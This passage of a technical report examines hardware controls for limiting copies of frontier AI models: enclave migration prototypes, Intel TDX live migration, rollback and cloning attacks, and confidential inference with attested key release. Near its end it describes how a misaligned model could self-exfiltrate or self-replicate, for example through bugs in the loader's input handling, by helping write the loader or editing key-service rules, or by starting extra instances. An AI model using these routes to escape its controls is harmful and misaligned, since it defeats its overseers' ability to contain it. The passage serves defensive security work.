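Gomes takes seriously the concern that chips able to block dangerous models can also block a dissident's model. He cites Jai Vipra's warning that governments could use such controls to monitor and shut down computing they found inconvenient, and Lennart Heim's point that even allied countries might avoid chips with a remote off switch.

He proposes dividing the power. Several parties would have to sign any order to slow down or disable hardware, much as the locks on some nuclear weapons require more than one person to agree. Independent auditors could inspect a tamper-evident log of every licence and enforcement action. The rules would lapse unless governments renewed them, and civil society groups would have formal seats in the oversight body.

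Petrie and colleagues also suggest protecting users with a permanent set of basic rules that a device could fall back on if its licence expired. This "bill of rights" for computing might always allow small clusters of chips to run. Those clusters would have to be too small to run a frontier model, or the off switch would not reliably stop one. Mistakes in the rules would be difficult to correct later because authorities could not easily force owners to install an update.

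Under the original idea for FlexHEG, no authority would need to know who owned a device or where it was. Petrie and colleagues have since concluded that early versions would probably need occasional physical inspections, and therefore a registry of owners and locations. Under a single-instance rule, authorities would also need to know which frontier models each owner was running and how many instances of each.

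## Research prototypes that move a protected program without duplicating it

Gomes's rule would need a way to move a running program to another machine without leaving a copy behind. The two prototypes he cites, TALOS and Keyfort, move a program running in an enclave along with its state, which is the data the program needs to resume where it stopped. TALOS works on Intel's SGX enclaves and on Keystone, an open-source enclave framework for processors that use the open RISC-V design. Keyfort's prototype also uses Keystone. Neither project reports a test on a large AI model.

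### How rollback and cloning are linked

When an enclave needs to keep data after it shuts down, it seals the data and hands it to the operating system to store. Sealing exposes tampering but doesn't show whether a saved state is the latest one. Someone who controls the operating system can therefore restart the program from an older state (a rollback). They can also start a second live copy of the program (a cloning attack).

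*The Forking Way* (Wilde, Gruel and colleagues, 2024) uses a small example to show how rollback and cloning attacks are connected. A program starts in state s₀ and receives input i₁, then i₂. Each new state depends on the previous state and the latest input, so the program should move to s₁ = f(s₀, i₁) and finish in s₂ = f(s₁, i₂). If an attacker rolls the program back to s₀ after i₁, it processes i₂ as if i₁ had never arrived and finishes in f(s₀, i₂). If the attacker instead clones the program in s₀ and sends i₁ to one copy and i₂ to the other, the second copy also finishes in f(s₀, i₂). Both attacks fork the program's history, so if the program limits password guesses, either one gives the attacker extra guesses.

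The usual defence against rollback is a monotonic counter, a number that can only go up. The program stores the current count with each saved state and rejects any state whose count is out of date. But two live copies can share one counter, so counters don't reliably stop cloning. Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026) examined 72 applications in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* and found 14 open to cloning, including three that used counters against rollback. Sealing doesn't help against a copy on the same machine, because every copy of a program there has the same sealing key. Intel acknowledges that SGX cannot tell the copies apart.

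Counters are also often unavailable. Briongos and colleagues say that SGX doesn't offer them in the cloud. *CVM-Store* (2026) reports that confidential virtual machines, in which the processor protects a whole virtual computer, also lack them and need an outside trusted party to confirm that saved data is current.

Cloning threatens model weights more directly than rollback does, because weights don't normally change during inference and an old copy is as good as a new one. Wilde and colleagues note that a program whose saved state never changes is immune to rollback but can still be cloned. The study of 72 applications by Briongos and colleagues lists seven for machine learning and rates none of them vulnerable to cloning. However, the researchers count a cloning attack only if it exploits the program's state in a meaningful way, whereas a second working copy would break a single-instance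 rule just by existing.

*No Forking Way* (Briongos and Soriente, 2023) describes CloneBuster, a clone detector that members of the same group had built earlier. An enclave uses it to look for copies of itself by measuring delays in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs on the machine share. CloneBuster detected clones with very few errors and slowed programs by at most 4%. It can tolerate a set number of authorised copies, but it detects only copies on the same machine as the enclave.

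### Why moving a program adds a risk

An enclave's sealing key and counters belong to one machine, so they stay behind when the program moves. Alder, Kurnikov and colleagues showed in *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State* (2018) that this made earlier migration methods unsafe. The source machine could be left with an old saved state and a counter that still matched it. The program could then be rolled back to that state and restarted there, creating a clone of the program already running on the new machine.

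One earlier method set a flag that kept the source from resuming. Its designers didn't say whether they saved the flag to disk. A restart would clear an unsaved flag, but a saved one would prevent the program from ever returning to that machine, because a legitimate return would look the same as an attack.

Alder and colleagues instead delete the source's counters before sending anything, and continue only once the hardware confirms the deletion. The destination then creates new counters that continue from the old values. Saved states on the source no longer match any existing counter, but the program can return to the source later with new counters. The program also gets a sealing key that moves with it, replacing the one tied to the machine.

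### TALOS

*Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (Vasileaidis, Schunter and colleagues, 2025) presents TALOS, a system designed for networks in which programs, including AI agents, move often between cloud servers and smaller devices. Each machine runs a Migration Service, a protected program that starts and supervises the others. Before taking part, the machine enrols with an Orchestrator, an authority that checks the service's configuration and signs a certificate for its key. The Orchestrator also supplies a reference pattern of the system calls (requests to the operating system) that each program should make while reloading its state.

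A migration begins when the target machine requests a program. The source checks the target's certificate and confirms that the program is running. It then pauses the program, has it export its state, and encrypts that state with a key that only the source and target can derive. It sends the encrypted state with a single-use random number. The target checks the source's certificate, verifies that nobody altered the state in transit, and launches the program.

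TALOS then checks how the program behaves on arrival. The target's service records the program's memory layout and system calls while the state reloads. It combines these with the random number into a short digest and sends the digest to the source. The source computes the expected digest and shuts down the original only if the two match. A digest from an earlier migration would fail because the random number would be different. The check can reveal a program that was altered or loaded incorrectly, but it covers only the reloading, not what the program does later.

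Each service prevents duplicates by keeping a registry that links a program's fingerprint to a flag showing whether the program is running. Each fingerprint has one slot, so the service will not start the same program twice. After a migration, the target marks the program as active and the source marks it as moved. TALOS transfers counter values to guard against rollback, much as Alder and colleagues do, but this helps only where the hardware has counters.

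Gomes quotes this one-to-one match, but it fits his rule poorly. The fingerprint identifies a program, not an instance of it, so 10,000 licensed instances of one model would share an identifier. Each registry also covers only one machine. Vasileaidis and colleagues conclude that only one active copy exists "across the infrastructure", but this holds only if the program was started on just one machine. The Orchestrator could set that policy at enrolment, but the registries don't share their entries, so they would not reveal a copy started separately on another machine.

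Another gap is that the target launches the program before the source has accepted the digest. If the digest gets lost, the source has a paused original and the target has a new copy. The published protocol doesn't specify how to determine which one to keep.

### Keyfort's six requirements

Keyfort, which the group behind CloneBuster published in March 2026, explicitly deals with that case. It places its controls in the security monitor, the trusted firmware that creates, runs and destroys enclaves on a RISC-V machine. The operating system can still request that an enclave start, but the monitor can refuse. The designers, who had cars and other connected devices in mind, set six requirements for updating or moving a program.

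| Requirement | What it means for a migration |
|---|---|
| S1, authenticity | Commands come from an authorised operator and involve the intended machines |
| S2, code integrity | The destination runs exactly the same program as the source |
| S3, confidentiality and integrity of state | Nobody can read or alter the state on the way |
| S4, protection against software rollback | Nobody can reinstall an older version of the program |
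| S5, atomicity | The source or the destination may be active, but never both |
| S6, state continuity | The program always resumes from its latest state, with no forked history |

Keyfort's designers compared it with six earlier migration systems, not including TALOS, and found that none met every requirement. They judged that the design by Alder and colleagues failed only the atomicity requirement.

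Keyfort blocks cloning when an enclave starts. The monitor counts the running enclaves with the same fingerprint and does not start another if the count has reached a limit. The default is one, but a program can specify a higher limit. The attestation report includes the limit so that a remote customer can check it. A commercial service would need to run a fixed, authorised number of copies, and Keyfort comes closer to supporting this than TALOS does. To block rollback, the monitor keeps counters for each program and a record of the latest version installed.

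### One Keyfort migration, step by step

1. The operator tells the destination's monitor to expect a certain program. The monitor checks that the operator has authority to do this and that the program isn't already running there.
2. The operator loads the program on the destination. The monitor creates an enclave for it but keeps the enclave locked.
3. The operator sends both monitors the details of the move, including the machines' public keys and the enclaves' fingerprints. Each monitor checks them and starts a timer.
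4. The source program obtains a one-time key from its monitor, encrypts its state, hands the result to the operator and stops accepting input.
5. The source's monitor pauses the source enclave. Only then does the destination's monitor unlock the new one.
6. The destination program receives the encrypted state, obtains the key from its own monitor and decrypts the state. It doesn't accept input yet.
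7. The destination program reports that it is ready. Its monitor instructs the source's monitor to destroy the source enclave, and the source's monitor does so and sends a confirmation.
8. When the confirmation arrives, the destination's monitor lets the program accept input and informs the source's monitor that the move is complete.

Both machines hold the state for a short time, but the monitors keep at least one of the two enclaves locked or paused throughout.

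### What happens when a migration fails midway

If something goes wrong before the source is destroyed, the timers run out, the source's monitor resumes the source, and the destination's monitor destroys the new enclave. If a monitor crashes, it reads its saved record of the migration when it restarts and takes the same action. The encrypted state from the failed attempt cannot be used later, because the next attempt uses a new key.

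If the source's monitor has destroyed the source but its confirmation is lost in step 7, the destination does not start accepting input, so neither copy works. The source's monitor may resend the confirmation a limited number of times before it alerts the operator. Keyfort therefore guarantees at most one active copy, but occasionally there is none. Its designers considered destroying the source later, which would have let the system recover automatically but could have left both copies active for a while.

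ConstMig, a system described in *Secure and Efficient Migration of Large Enclaves in a Data Center* (Kumar, Panda and Sarangi, 2023), is even stricter. It never lets the source resume after sending the migration key, so a failure after that point loses both copies. A web service could probably restart from a backup. The owner of an expensive model would want a backup too, but whoever controlled it could start a second instance without using the migration protocol.

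Keyfort's recovery also relies on storage that an attacker can't roll back. If someone restored an outdated record of a migration, both copies could be left running, or neither. Rollback protection therefore matters even for a model whose weights never change, because the record of where the model is running does change.

### Speed, and the size of what moves

Keyfort adds about 750 lines of code to the monitor, of which 540 handle updates and migration. A small addition is easier to check for mistakes, and a mistake in the monitor could undermine every enclave on the machine. The designers tested it on two inexpensive single-board computers with 8 gigabytes of memory each. Moving up to 16 kilobytes of state took 1.3 to 1.5 seconds, and the program was unavailable for less than 0.7 seconds of that time. Moving 1 megabyte took 4.5 seconds, and the program was unavailable for 3.7 seconds. The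 designers recommend keeping the state below 4 kilobytes for delay-sensitive services.

Vasileaidis and colleagues tested TALOS on an Intel server, with 1,000 runs for each type of application. On average, preparing and exporting the state took 259 milliseconds, importing and checking it took 462, and the final verification took 86. These add up to 807 milliseconds, but the paper's text gives a total of about 550 and doesn't explain the difference. TALOS took roughly twice as long as rsync, a common file-copying tool that does none of these security checks, in a comparison that left out network delays. On a RISC-V board, inspecting the program's memory layout alone took 868 milliseconds.

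Neither paper tests a workload anywhere near the size of a terabyte of weights, which is about 60 million times as large as 16 kilobytes. If Keyfort's interruption kept growing at the rate seen between 16 kilobytes and 1 megabyte, moving a terabyte would take more than a month. That estimate mostly reflects the slow boards, which couldn't hold a model that large.

Kumar and colleagues' measurements are a better guide to server hardware. They paused an SGX program, copied it over a 1-gigabit-per-second link and restarted it, which took about 8 seconds for 1 gigabyte and 160 seconds for 20 gigabytes. At that rate, a terabyte would take a little over two hours. ConstMig shortens the interruption by 77% to 96% compared with an earlier system by restarting the program at the destination after sending only a small part of its memory, then sending the rest.

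Alder and colleagues found that transferring their migratable sealing key takes the same time however much data it protects, while the time to transfer the encrypted data grows with its size. A large model would therefore not slow the key transfer, but the destination would still need to receive the weights, decrypt them and load them into memory before the model could run. None of these experiments measured how long those steps take for a large model, and none used a GPU.

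### What each system has to trust

Both prototypes depend on the processor to isolate enclaves correctly. TALOS also depends on its Migration Service and on Gramine, software that lets ordinary programs run inside SGX. TALOS adds about 30 lines of code to Gramine. It doesn't defend against side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from clues such as timing or patterns of memory access.

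Migration depends on trusting the Orchestrator during enrolment, although Vasileaidis and colleagues say it doesn't rely on a trusted third party. The Orchestrator decides which machines may take part, and a dishonest Orchestrator could approve a machine that keeps duplicates. It has no role after enrolment, so the protocol gives it no way to exclude a machine that someone compromises later.

Keyfort relies on the monitor's firmware, on storage that resists rollback, and on an operator who names genuine monitors when ordering a move. Keyfort's prototype and TALOS's RISC-V version both build on Keystone. Keystone's *Getting Started* describes the current version as neither formally verified nor mature and recommends it only for research.

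Each Keyfort monitor counts only the enclaves on its own machine, so a limit of one enclave per machine would still permit 100 instances if somebody installed the program separately on 100 machines. An overall limit would depend on whoever releases the key to the weights.

Both systems also need the program to cooperate. A TALOS program exports its own state, and a Keyfort program receives the one-time key and does the encryption itself. Alder and colleagues say that their migration code can protect only an enclave that cooperates. Assuming cooperation is reasonable for a database whose owner wants it to move safely, but less safe for a program containing a model that might try to copy itself, which neither prototype was designed to handle.

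## Intel's live migration of protected virtual machines

Intel has built a move-only rule into commercial server processors, and the rule works without help from the program being moved. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protect a whole virtual machine, called a trust domain. Since version 1.5, TDX has supported live migration, in which a cloud provider moves a trust domain to another server with only a brief interruption, for example to replace hardware or install updates. Only "a single instance" of a migrating trust domain may run at any time, according to *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026), a review that Google carried out with Intel's support.

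TDX treats the cloud provider's own software as a possible attacker, especially the hypervisor, which runs the virtual machines on a server. The hypervisor gives each protected virtual machine, called a trust domain, memory and processor time, but it should not be able to read its contents. The TDX module, Intel firmware that runs in a protected mode of the processor, enforces this separation. During a migration, the hypervisors on the two servers transfer the data, while the TDX modules encrypt and check it and control which server may run the trust domain.

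Intel's (2025) specification for TDX migration describes the trust domain's role as passive. The protocol requires no action from the software inside, which usually doesn't detect the move. Unlike a program moved by TALOS or Keyfort, a model inside a trust domain would have no step to perform, so it couldn't sabotage the move by skipping one.

### The protocol, stage by stage

| Stage | Source | Destination |
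|---|---|---|
| Binding, attestation and key exchange | May run | Can't run |
| Copying memory | May run | Can't run |
| Pause | Can't run | Can't run |
| Start token | Can't run | Can't run |
| Commitment | Can't run | May run |
| Abort before the start token | May run again | Can't run |
| Abort after the start token but before commitment | May run again once it has an abort token | Can't run |

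Whoever builds a trust domain has to prepare it for migration at the start, by marking it as migratable and linking it to a migration service, a separate trust domain that will negotiate any future move. Intel calls this link a binding. It has to be in place, at least provisionally, before the TDX module completes the fingerprint used for attestation. A customer can therefore see from the attestation report that the trust domain can migrate, and which migration service it depends on, before sending it any secrets. For the move itself, the hypervisor on the destination server creates an empty trust domain and binds a migration service to that one too.

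The two migration services then verify each other's attestation and set up an encrypted channel. They check the servers against a migration policy, which might require particular processor features or a minimum firmware version. TDX doesn't impose its own policy, so the people who write and configure the migration service decide how strict this check is.

Next, each TDX module generates a 256-bit session key, and its migration service passes the key to the other side. One key protects the data going to the destination and the other protects the replies. Intel warns that a migration service must never send the same key to more than one counterpart, because someone might then be able to migrate one trust domain to several destinations. The module makes this mistake less likely by generating a new key for each request. But it can't prevent a badly written service from sending one key to two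 counterparts, and Intel allows any vendor to write a migration service. The single-instance rule therefore depends partly on software outside the TDX module.

Once the keys are in place, the source's hypervisor starts sending memory to the destination in encrypted 4-kilobyte pages. The virtual machine keeps running and changing its memory during the transfer, so the source's module tracks which pages have changed since they were sent. If a page has changed, the hypervisor must send the new version before the source can hand over to the destination. The modules also number the data so that a hypervisor can't pass off an old page as the latest one.

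Model weights should suit this method well because they stay fixed during inference, so the server would need to send each page of weights only once. A terabyte of weights fills about 244 million pages, which a 10-gigabit link would take about 13 minutes to send. The model could answer questions for nearly all of that time, a large improvement on the research prototypes, which stop the program while its state moves. This advantage applies only to weights in the server's main memory, however, and large models usually run from GPU memory.

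The hypervisor then pauses the source, and the module stops all of the source's virtual processors. The data that could not be sent earlier, such as the contents of processor registers, then moves to the destination. Intel expects this pause to be short enough that network connections usually survive it. TDX also supports cold migration, in which the trust domain is suspended for the whole transfer and connections may break.

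Before the source hands over, its module checks that the remaining state has been sent and that no page already sent is out of date. It then issues a start token, a short message authenticated with the session key, to confirm that the source virtual machine will not run. After that, the source's hypervisor can't restart the virtual machine. The destination's module verifies the token and uses a count inside it to check that everything sent so far has arrived.

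In a separate step, the destination's hypervisor sends its module a commit request, and the module then lets the trust domain run. If some of the memory is still on the source server, the destination can fetch pages as it needs them, which Intel calls post-copy. The old trust domain stays on the source server, unable to run, until the hypervisor there deletes it.

### Why both sides can't run

A migration can fail at any of these stages, and the protocol for aborting it depends on whether the source has issued the start token. If it hasn't, the source's hypervisor can safely cancel the move and let the source continue, because the destination can't run without the token.

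After the start token is issued, only the destination can cancel the migration. To do so, its module permanently disables the new trust domain and issues an abort token confirming that the destination will not run. The source's module checks this token and lets the source resume. Once the destination has committed, its module won't issue an abort token, so the source can't resume.

These rules prevent the source and the destination from both running. The source may run only if it has never issued a start token or has since received an abort token. The destination may run only if it has accepted a start token and committed, and a destination that has committed can't have issued an abort token. The hypervisors carry the tokens and could delay or destroy them, but they couldn't forge them because only the TDX modules and the migration services have the session keys. In a draft revision of the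 specification, Intel (2026) says that the source or the destination may run after a migration, "but not both", even if an error interrupts the migration.

The drawback, as with Keyfort's atomicity rule, is that occasionally neither side is allowed to run. If the destination server broke down permanently after the source had issued the start token, it seems nobody could produce the abort token that the source would need to resume. The model's owner would then have to restore it from a backup of the weights, with the same risk of a second instance as in the research prototypes. Intel's security goals for TDX don't include availability, since a hypervisor can always stop a trust domain by denying it resources.

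### Why Intel doesn't support stored snapshots

Operators of ordinary virtual machines often save a snapshot, a stored copy of a running machine that they can load later. Intel's specification explicitly leaves out snapshots of trust domains. Both kinds of migration require the source and destination servers to be switched on throughout, whereas a snapshot can be stored for any length of time and doesn't require both servers to be on at once.

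Intel's stated reason is that snapshots have "additional platform security requirements" which the specification doesn't cover. Intel doesn't list them, but the protocol suggests that the problem would be reuse of a stored image. In a migration, one particular destination receives the start token and must either commit or give up its right to run. A stored image isn't tied to a destination, so unless something kept a lasting record of its use, an operator could clone the trust domain by loading the same image on two servers, or roll it back by loading last month's image today.

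Recording the encrypted traffic of a migration should not produce a usable snapshot, because the TDX modules destroy the session keys when the trust domain that holds them is deleted or when new keys replace them. A trust domain may move as many times as its provider likes, but each move needs a new session with new keys.

The specification mentions one alternative, in which a trust domain restores a saved image by itself. The software inside would then have to ensure that the image is used only once. That might be acceptable for a bank's database, but it would be a poor arrangement for a model that could influence that software, because the trust domain would lose the passive role that makes TDX migration attractive.

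### What Google and Microsoft found

Google and Intel examined TDX 1.5 in the second and third quarters of 2025 and published their assessment in February 2026. They concentrated on the TDX module, especially live migration and a feature that lets a trust domain contain other virtual machines. Swidowski and colleagues tested the module on a real TDX server and used Google's Gemini models to help analyse the code. They didn't look for attacks that infer secrets from a trust domain's pattern of memory access.

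The review also left out Intel's migration service, which the reviewers say was not considered ready. This is the review's largest gap with respect to copying, because the migration service has to ensure that each session key goes to only one destination. A flaw in the service could undermine the single-instance rule even if the TDX module worked perfectly.

Version 1.5 added 34,862 lines of code to the module's firmware, of which 8,034 define the data formats, processor settings and state tables that migration requires. Keyfort added about 750 lines to its security monitor. These figures overstate Keyfort's advantage, because Intel's includes features other than migration and Intel has to move an entire virtual machine with several processors while it runs. Still, every trust domain on the server has to trust all of Intel's added code, and reviewers found many problems in it.

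The reviewers found five vulnerabilities. The worst allowed a hypervisor to compromise a trust domain completely, and scored 7.9 on the standard 10-point severity scale. The other four could leak the TDX module's confidential memory and scored between 4.1 and 4.4. The reviewers also reported 11 bugs and possible improvements that Intel doesn't classify as vulnerabilities.

The worst flaw was in the code that imports a trust domain at its destination during migration. A malicious hypervisor there could make the trust domain arrive in debugging mode, which gives the hypervisor full access to the trust domain's memory and lets it read secrets and alter contents. The flaw affected only trust domains marked as migratable. Two of the four lesser flaws were also in migration code, one in the import of data and the other in the binding of a migration service.

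Swidowski and colleagues don't describe any of the five flaws as breaking the single-instance rule, but they say an attacker who exploited the worst one could use the migrated data to construct another trust domain. Reading model weights does nearly the same harm as duplicating them, which isn't true of a database. A hypervisor that could read decrypted weights from memory could save them to a file and run them on any suitable hardware, with or without TDX, even if the protocol still guaranteed that the original trust domain was unique.

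Intel fixed all five vulnerabilities in versions 1.5.24, 1.5.25 and 2.0.14 of the module, depending on the processor. It delivered the updates between September and December 2025, before the vulnerabilities became public. Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws against customers of its protected virtual machines.

Customers still have to make sure the servers they use have the fix. Swidowski and colleagues advised them to check that their trust domains had migration turned off until the update was fully deployed. After that, customers should check that the migration policy requires a recent enough version, because a lax policy could let a trust domain move from a repaired server to a vulnerable one. Attestation won't necessarily catch this in time, because TDX doesn't require a trust domain to repeat attestation after it moves. A customer who checks only at the start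 is relying on the policy to keep the trust domain off vulnerable servers. Intel acknowledges that the customer is in effect trusting every server to which the trust domain could migrate.

Microsoft and Intel had also reviewed version 1.5 with live migration, and their report, which Swidowski and colleagues cite, describes several vulnerabilities in the module's firmware. Google and Intel had earlier found several in version 1.0. Intel opened TDX's source code to outside experts and fixed what they reported, which is how such firmware improves, so it would be unfair to call TDX unusually weak because of these findings. But a developer deciding whether to entrust valuable weights to it should expect more flaws. Intel was still revising the migration specification in June 2026, according to its documentation page, which dates the design guide for migration services to December 2023.

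### A unique machine and a unique file

Intel's rule applies to a running trust domain, whereas a model's weights are data that somebody loads into one. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights file could build a trust domain on each of two servers and load the file into both. Neither trust domain would have migrated, so no start or abort tokens would be involved, and the protocol would treat them as two different machines, each running once.

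Neither TDX module would detect a problem. Each one manages the trust domains on its own server, and the protocol connects two modules only when a trust domain moves between them. Attestation wouldn't reveal the problem either, because two trust domains built the same way have the same basic fingerprint and would both pass the customer's check.

Suppose a provider runs 100 trust domains, all with the same model. Migrating each of them every day for a year would never bring the number running above 100. But the provider could add a 101st just by starting one, and so could a rogue model with access to the weights file and permission to create trust domains.

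The protocol moves a trust domain's private memory and the state of its virtual processors, but not the contents of attached devices such as GPUs. TDX Connect, an extension introduced with version 2.0, lets a trust domain work securely with devices that support it, but the hypervisor has to detach them before it pauses the source for migration. All of the private memory must then arrive before the destination starts, so post-copy isn't available. A model that runs on GPUs would have to load its weights into different GPUs after the move, and something other than the migration protocol would have to ensure that the old GPUs no longer held them.

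Within these limits, the protocol moves a virtual machine without creating an extra running instance, so anyone trying to limit the number of instances can concentrate on how new ones start. For encrypted weights, that means controlling which trust domains receive the key.

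## Confidential GPUs and keys released only to attested machines

A key service is a server that holds decryption keys and controls which programs may use them. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), explains how a developer could combine a key service with enclaves to keep its weights encrypted everywhere except inside attested hardware.

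The design assumes that the model's owner, its users and the company supplying the servers don't trust one another. It also assumes that an attacker may control everything outside the enclave, including the operating system, the network and the storage. Homomorphic encryption would make it possible to compute with the weights without decrypting them, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider it too immature for models of this size.

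### How the key reaches the enclave

The developer encrypts the weights and stores them in ordinary cloud storage, which no longer needs the strongest protection. On each server that will run the model, the host's software starts an enclave containing a loader, a program that decrypts the weights and runs inference on them. The loader contains no secrets, so anyone may inspect it. Its only connection to the outside is a fixed channel through the host.

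To get the key that decrypts the weights, the loader generates a temporary public and private key. It then obtains an attestation report that includes the public key and sends it to the key service. The service checks the hardware's signature and compares the loader's fingerprint with the approved one. If both checks pass, it encrypts the decryption key with the loader's public key and sends it back. The host carries this message but can't read it, because the matching private key never leaves the enclave.

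Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief could still keep a copy of the encrypted file for years and wait for the key to leak or the encryption to fail.

The arrangement also protects the weights only during inference. Unless the developer trained the model inside enclaves, a readable copy of the weights exists before anyone encrypts them, and a forgotten backup of it would defeat the scheme. The developer can destroy the readable copy after encrypting it, or train the model in enclaves, which is a much bigger engineering project.

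### Where the key service runs

A cloud company's own key service is the most convenient choice, and some can already check attestation reports. But anyone who can edit the service's access rules can give themselves permission to decrypt the weights. An intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account could do this, and the cloud company could bypass the rules. A developer can avoid depending on the cloud company by running the key service on its own machine, but then it has to protect the keys and check attestation reports correctly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe both tasks as challenging.

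The strictest option puts the key service inside the enclave, so the key never leaves protected hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the RAND study of weight security effectively requires this at its two highest security levels, which are meant to defend against states and similarly capable attackers. This design is awkward to build today because some enclaves have no permanent storage for the key.

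Wherever the key service runs, engineers must keep its rules up to date. If they replace a flawed loader, they must also configure the service to reject the old version. Otherwise the old loader would still pass attestation, because it would still match the program specified in the rules.

### Two ways to protect the accelerator

Large models run on accelerators such as GPUs, which are separate from the server's main processor, the CPU. The weights must stay unreadable on their way from storage to the accelerator, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare two designs for this.

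In the native design, the accelerator has its own enclave features, including private memory, encryption, attestation and a way to turn off debugging tools. The key service can then give the key to the accelerator alone, and the CPU only forwards encrypted data. Alternatively, the CPU can decrypt the weights and re-encrypt them for the accelerator, but then it needs an enclave too. Nvidia's H100, the first GPU with confidential computing, fits this two-enclave design. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Hazy Research, a Stanford group that set up private chat on an H100, explains that the CPU process that launches the GPU's work handles both the users' text and the weights.

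The bridged design is for accelerators without these features. The developer attaches the accelerator to an enclave on the CPU, either with hardware controls that let only the enclave reach it or by treating an entire virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the enclave. This lets developers use chips they already have. But the weights cross to the accelerator unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that the approach "is not airtight". Developers who use a whole virtual machine must also trust its operating system and everything else installed there.

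Anthropic chose something close to the bridged design for its early work because not all accelerators fully support confidential computing. Its *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a small loader that runs in a separate virtual machine and looks like an accelerator to the rest of the inference software. That software never handles the weights in readable form, so engineers can change it freely without putting the weights at risk.

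For now, Anthropic would rely on its computing providers to secure their buildings and hypervisors. That is a large concession, because enclaves are supposed to remove the need to trust the provider. Anthropic says a hardware root of trust attached to the accelerator would let it trust much less of the system, and asks chip designers to add one.

Neither design fully covers a frontier model, which runs on several accelerators at once. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the accelerator as a single device, and their paper does not address the security of the links between accelerators.

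### Adoption and cost in 2026

Some companies already sell inference of this kind. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a service called Model Vault Encrypted, which runs models on confidential GPUs and in virtual machines protected by Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. An Intel service checks the attestation. The main purpose is to protect customers. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, the infrastructure provider, the model's provider and Cohere should all be unable to read a customer's prompts or the responses.

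NVIDIA has published a reference design that would let a developer install a proprietary model on a customer's premises and keep "exclusive control of model weights and source code". This would appeal to businesses with sensitive data, but it would put the weights in many buildings the developer doesn't control, where the customer's staff can open the servers. If the aim is to stop copying, keeping the same protected hardware in a few guarded data centres is much safer.

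The technology is less settled among frontier developers. Anthropic calls its post a sketch of early research and doesn't commit to a product. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked the adoption of confidential computing fourth among the most important tasks in AI security, four places above a secure weight module, a device that would never release the weights. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a 2026 forum post, predicts that systems like these will become the default because one investment in the same protections would secure both users' privacy and the developer's secrets.

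The slowdown should be modest for a model on one GPU, because most of the extra work is encrypting data that passes between the CPU and the GPU. A terabyte of weights passes between them only when an instance starts. Afterwards the traffic is mainly text, and a 1,000-word prompt is about 6 kilobytes. Encryption therefore makes instances slower to start but barely affects how fast they answer questions. Splitting a model across many GPUs produces much more traffic that needs encrypting, but FlexHEG's designers estimated that the overhead would be small, which suggests that performance isn't the main obstacle even then.

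### Counting the machines that hold the key

A key service controls which machines may run a model. Because every suitable machine passes attestation, the service limits the number of machines only if it also counts them and refuses requests once the count reaches a maximum.

The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic doesn't include a count of running instances. They recommend recording every use of the key service so that the owner can trace illicit decryption, but those records only show how many times machines have received the key. A machine that has the key can keep running without requesting it again. A reliable count would also need proof that old instances have stopped. TDX migration provides this proof when an instance moves, but sending a key to a new machine doesn't stop any existing instance.

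For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to decrypt the weights. While the service is offline, the number of machines with the key can't grow unless a loader passes the key on. This cap is crude but effective for a model that runs on the same few machines for months. It would work poorly for a commercial service, which starts and stops instances all day.

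Putting the key service inside the enclave is the strictest option against theft, but it could make it harder to count running copies. If every enclave had its own key service, no central service would have to approve each start. A developer worried about both theft and self-replication would need a separate authority to keep the count, even if that authority never held the key.

### A hostile program inside the enclave

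Enclaves protect a program from a hostile host, but here the suspect model itself runs inside the enclave. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, confidential computing should keep weights and keys from administrators of the host, hypervisor, storage and network. It doesn't protect against a malicious virtual machine image supplied by the model's provider, flawed inference code inside the enclave, or a compromised administrator of attestation or key release.

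The enclave still offers more protection against the model than that list suggests, because a language model's actions usually take place outside it. Inside the enclave, the loader multiplies numbers and sends out text. If the model is an agent, its harness reads the text and carries out the commands. When the harness and its tools run outside the enclave, a model looking for its own weights, much like a hostile administrator, may find the encrypted file but can't get the key. A developer who moved the harness into the enclave, perhaps to keep a customer's data private, would lose this protection unless another barrier separated the harness from the weights.

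The protection then depends on the loader releasing only the model's answers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that the loader must use the weights only as inference requires, and that all parties should be able to audit its source code. An audit wouldn't catch tampering with the tools that turn the source code into a working program, so they also recommend reproducible builds, in which several parties build the program separately and check that the results are identical. In Anthropic's design, the loader also refuses to run any program that its build server hasn't signed, and the server signs only code that several engineers have reviewed.

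A misaligned model could get past these checks in two ways. First, the code that reads the loader's input might have a bug that lets an attacker run commands inside the enclave. A model can influence some of that input, for instance when the harness returns the results of commands the model ran. Second, developers now use models as programmers, and a model that helps write the loader, or that can change the key service's rules, could weaken the protection without attacking the enclave. Review by several engineers helps if they read the code closely, but keeping models away from these systems altogether would be safer.

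Security specialists have begun to treat this as a separate problem. *AI Security Priorities* ranks the study of AI systems that attack their own hosting infrastructure fifth among the most cost-effective tasks. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report includes "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" among the pathways it assesses.

Limits on outbound data are another barrier if the loader fails. Anthropic lists them in its safeguards report, along with a requirement that two people authorise sensitive access. Anthropic may add a further limit at the loader.

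A rogue instance in the developer's own data centre would get past all of these protections if it used the approved loader on an approved machine, because the request to the key service would look normal. Anthropic has considered making the loader run inference only with a signature from a safety classifier, a program that screens for harmful content. This could limit the damage, because an unauthorised instance that used the approved loader would have to pass the same screening as any other.

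### Physical attacks on enclaves

In 2025, academic researchers published three ways to attack enclaves with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's processor and its memory. Two of them, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on DDR4, an older generation of server memory (Intel, 2025). The third, TEE.fail, followed in October and worked on DDR5, the memory in current servers (SecurityWeek, *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*). *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described a cheaper DDR5 attack in September 2026.

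| Attack | What it exposed | Cost of equipment | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
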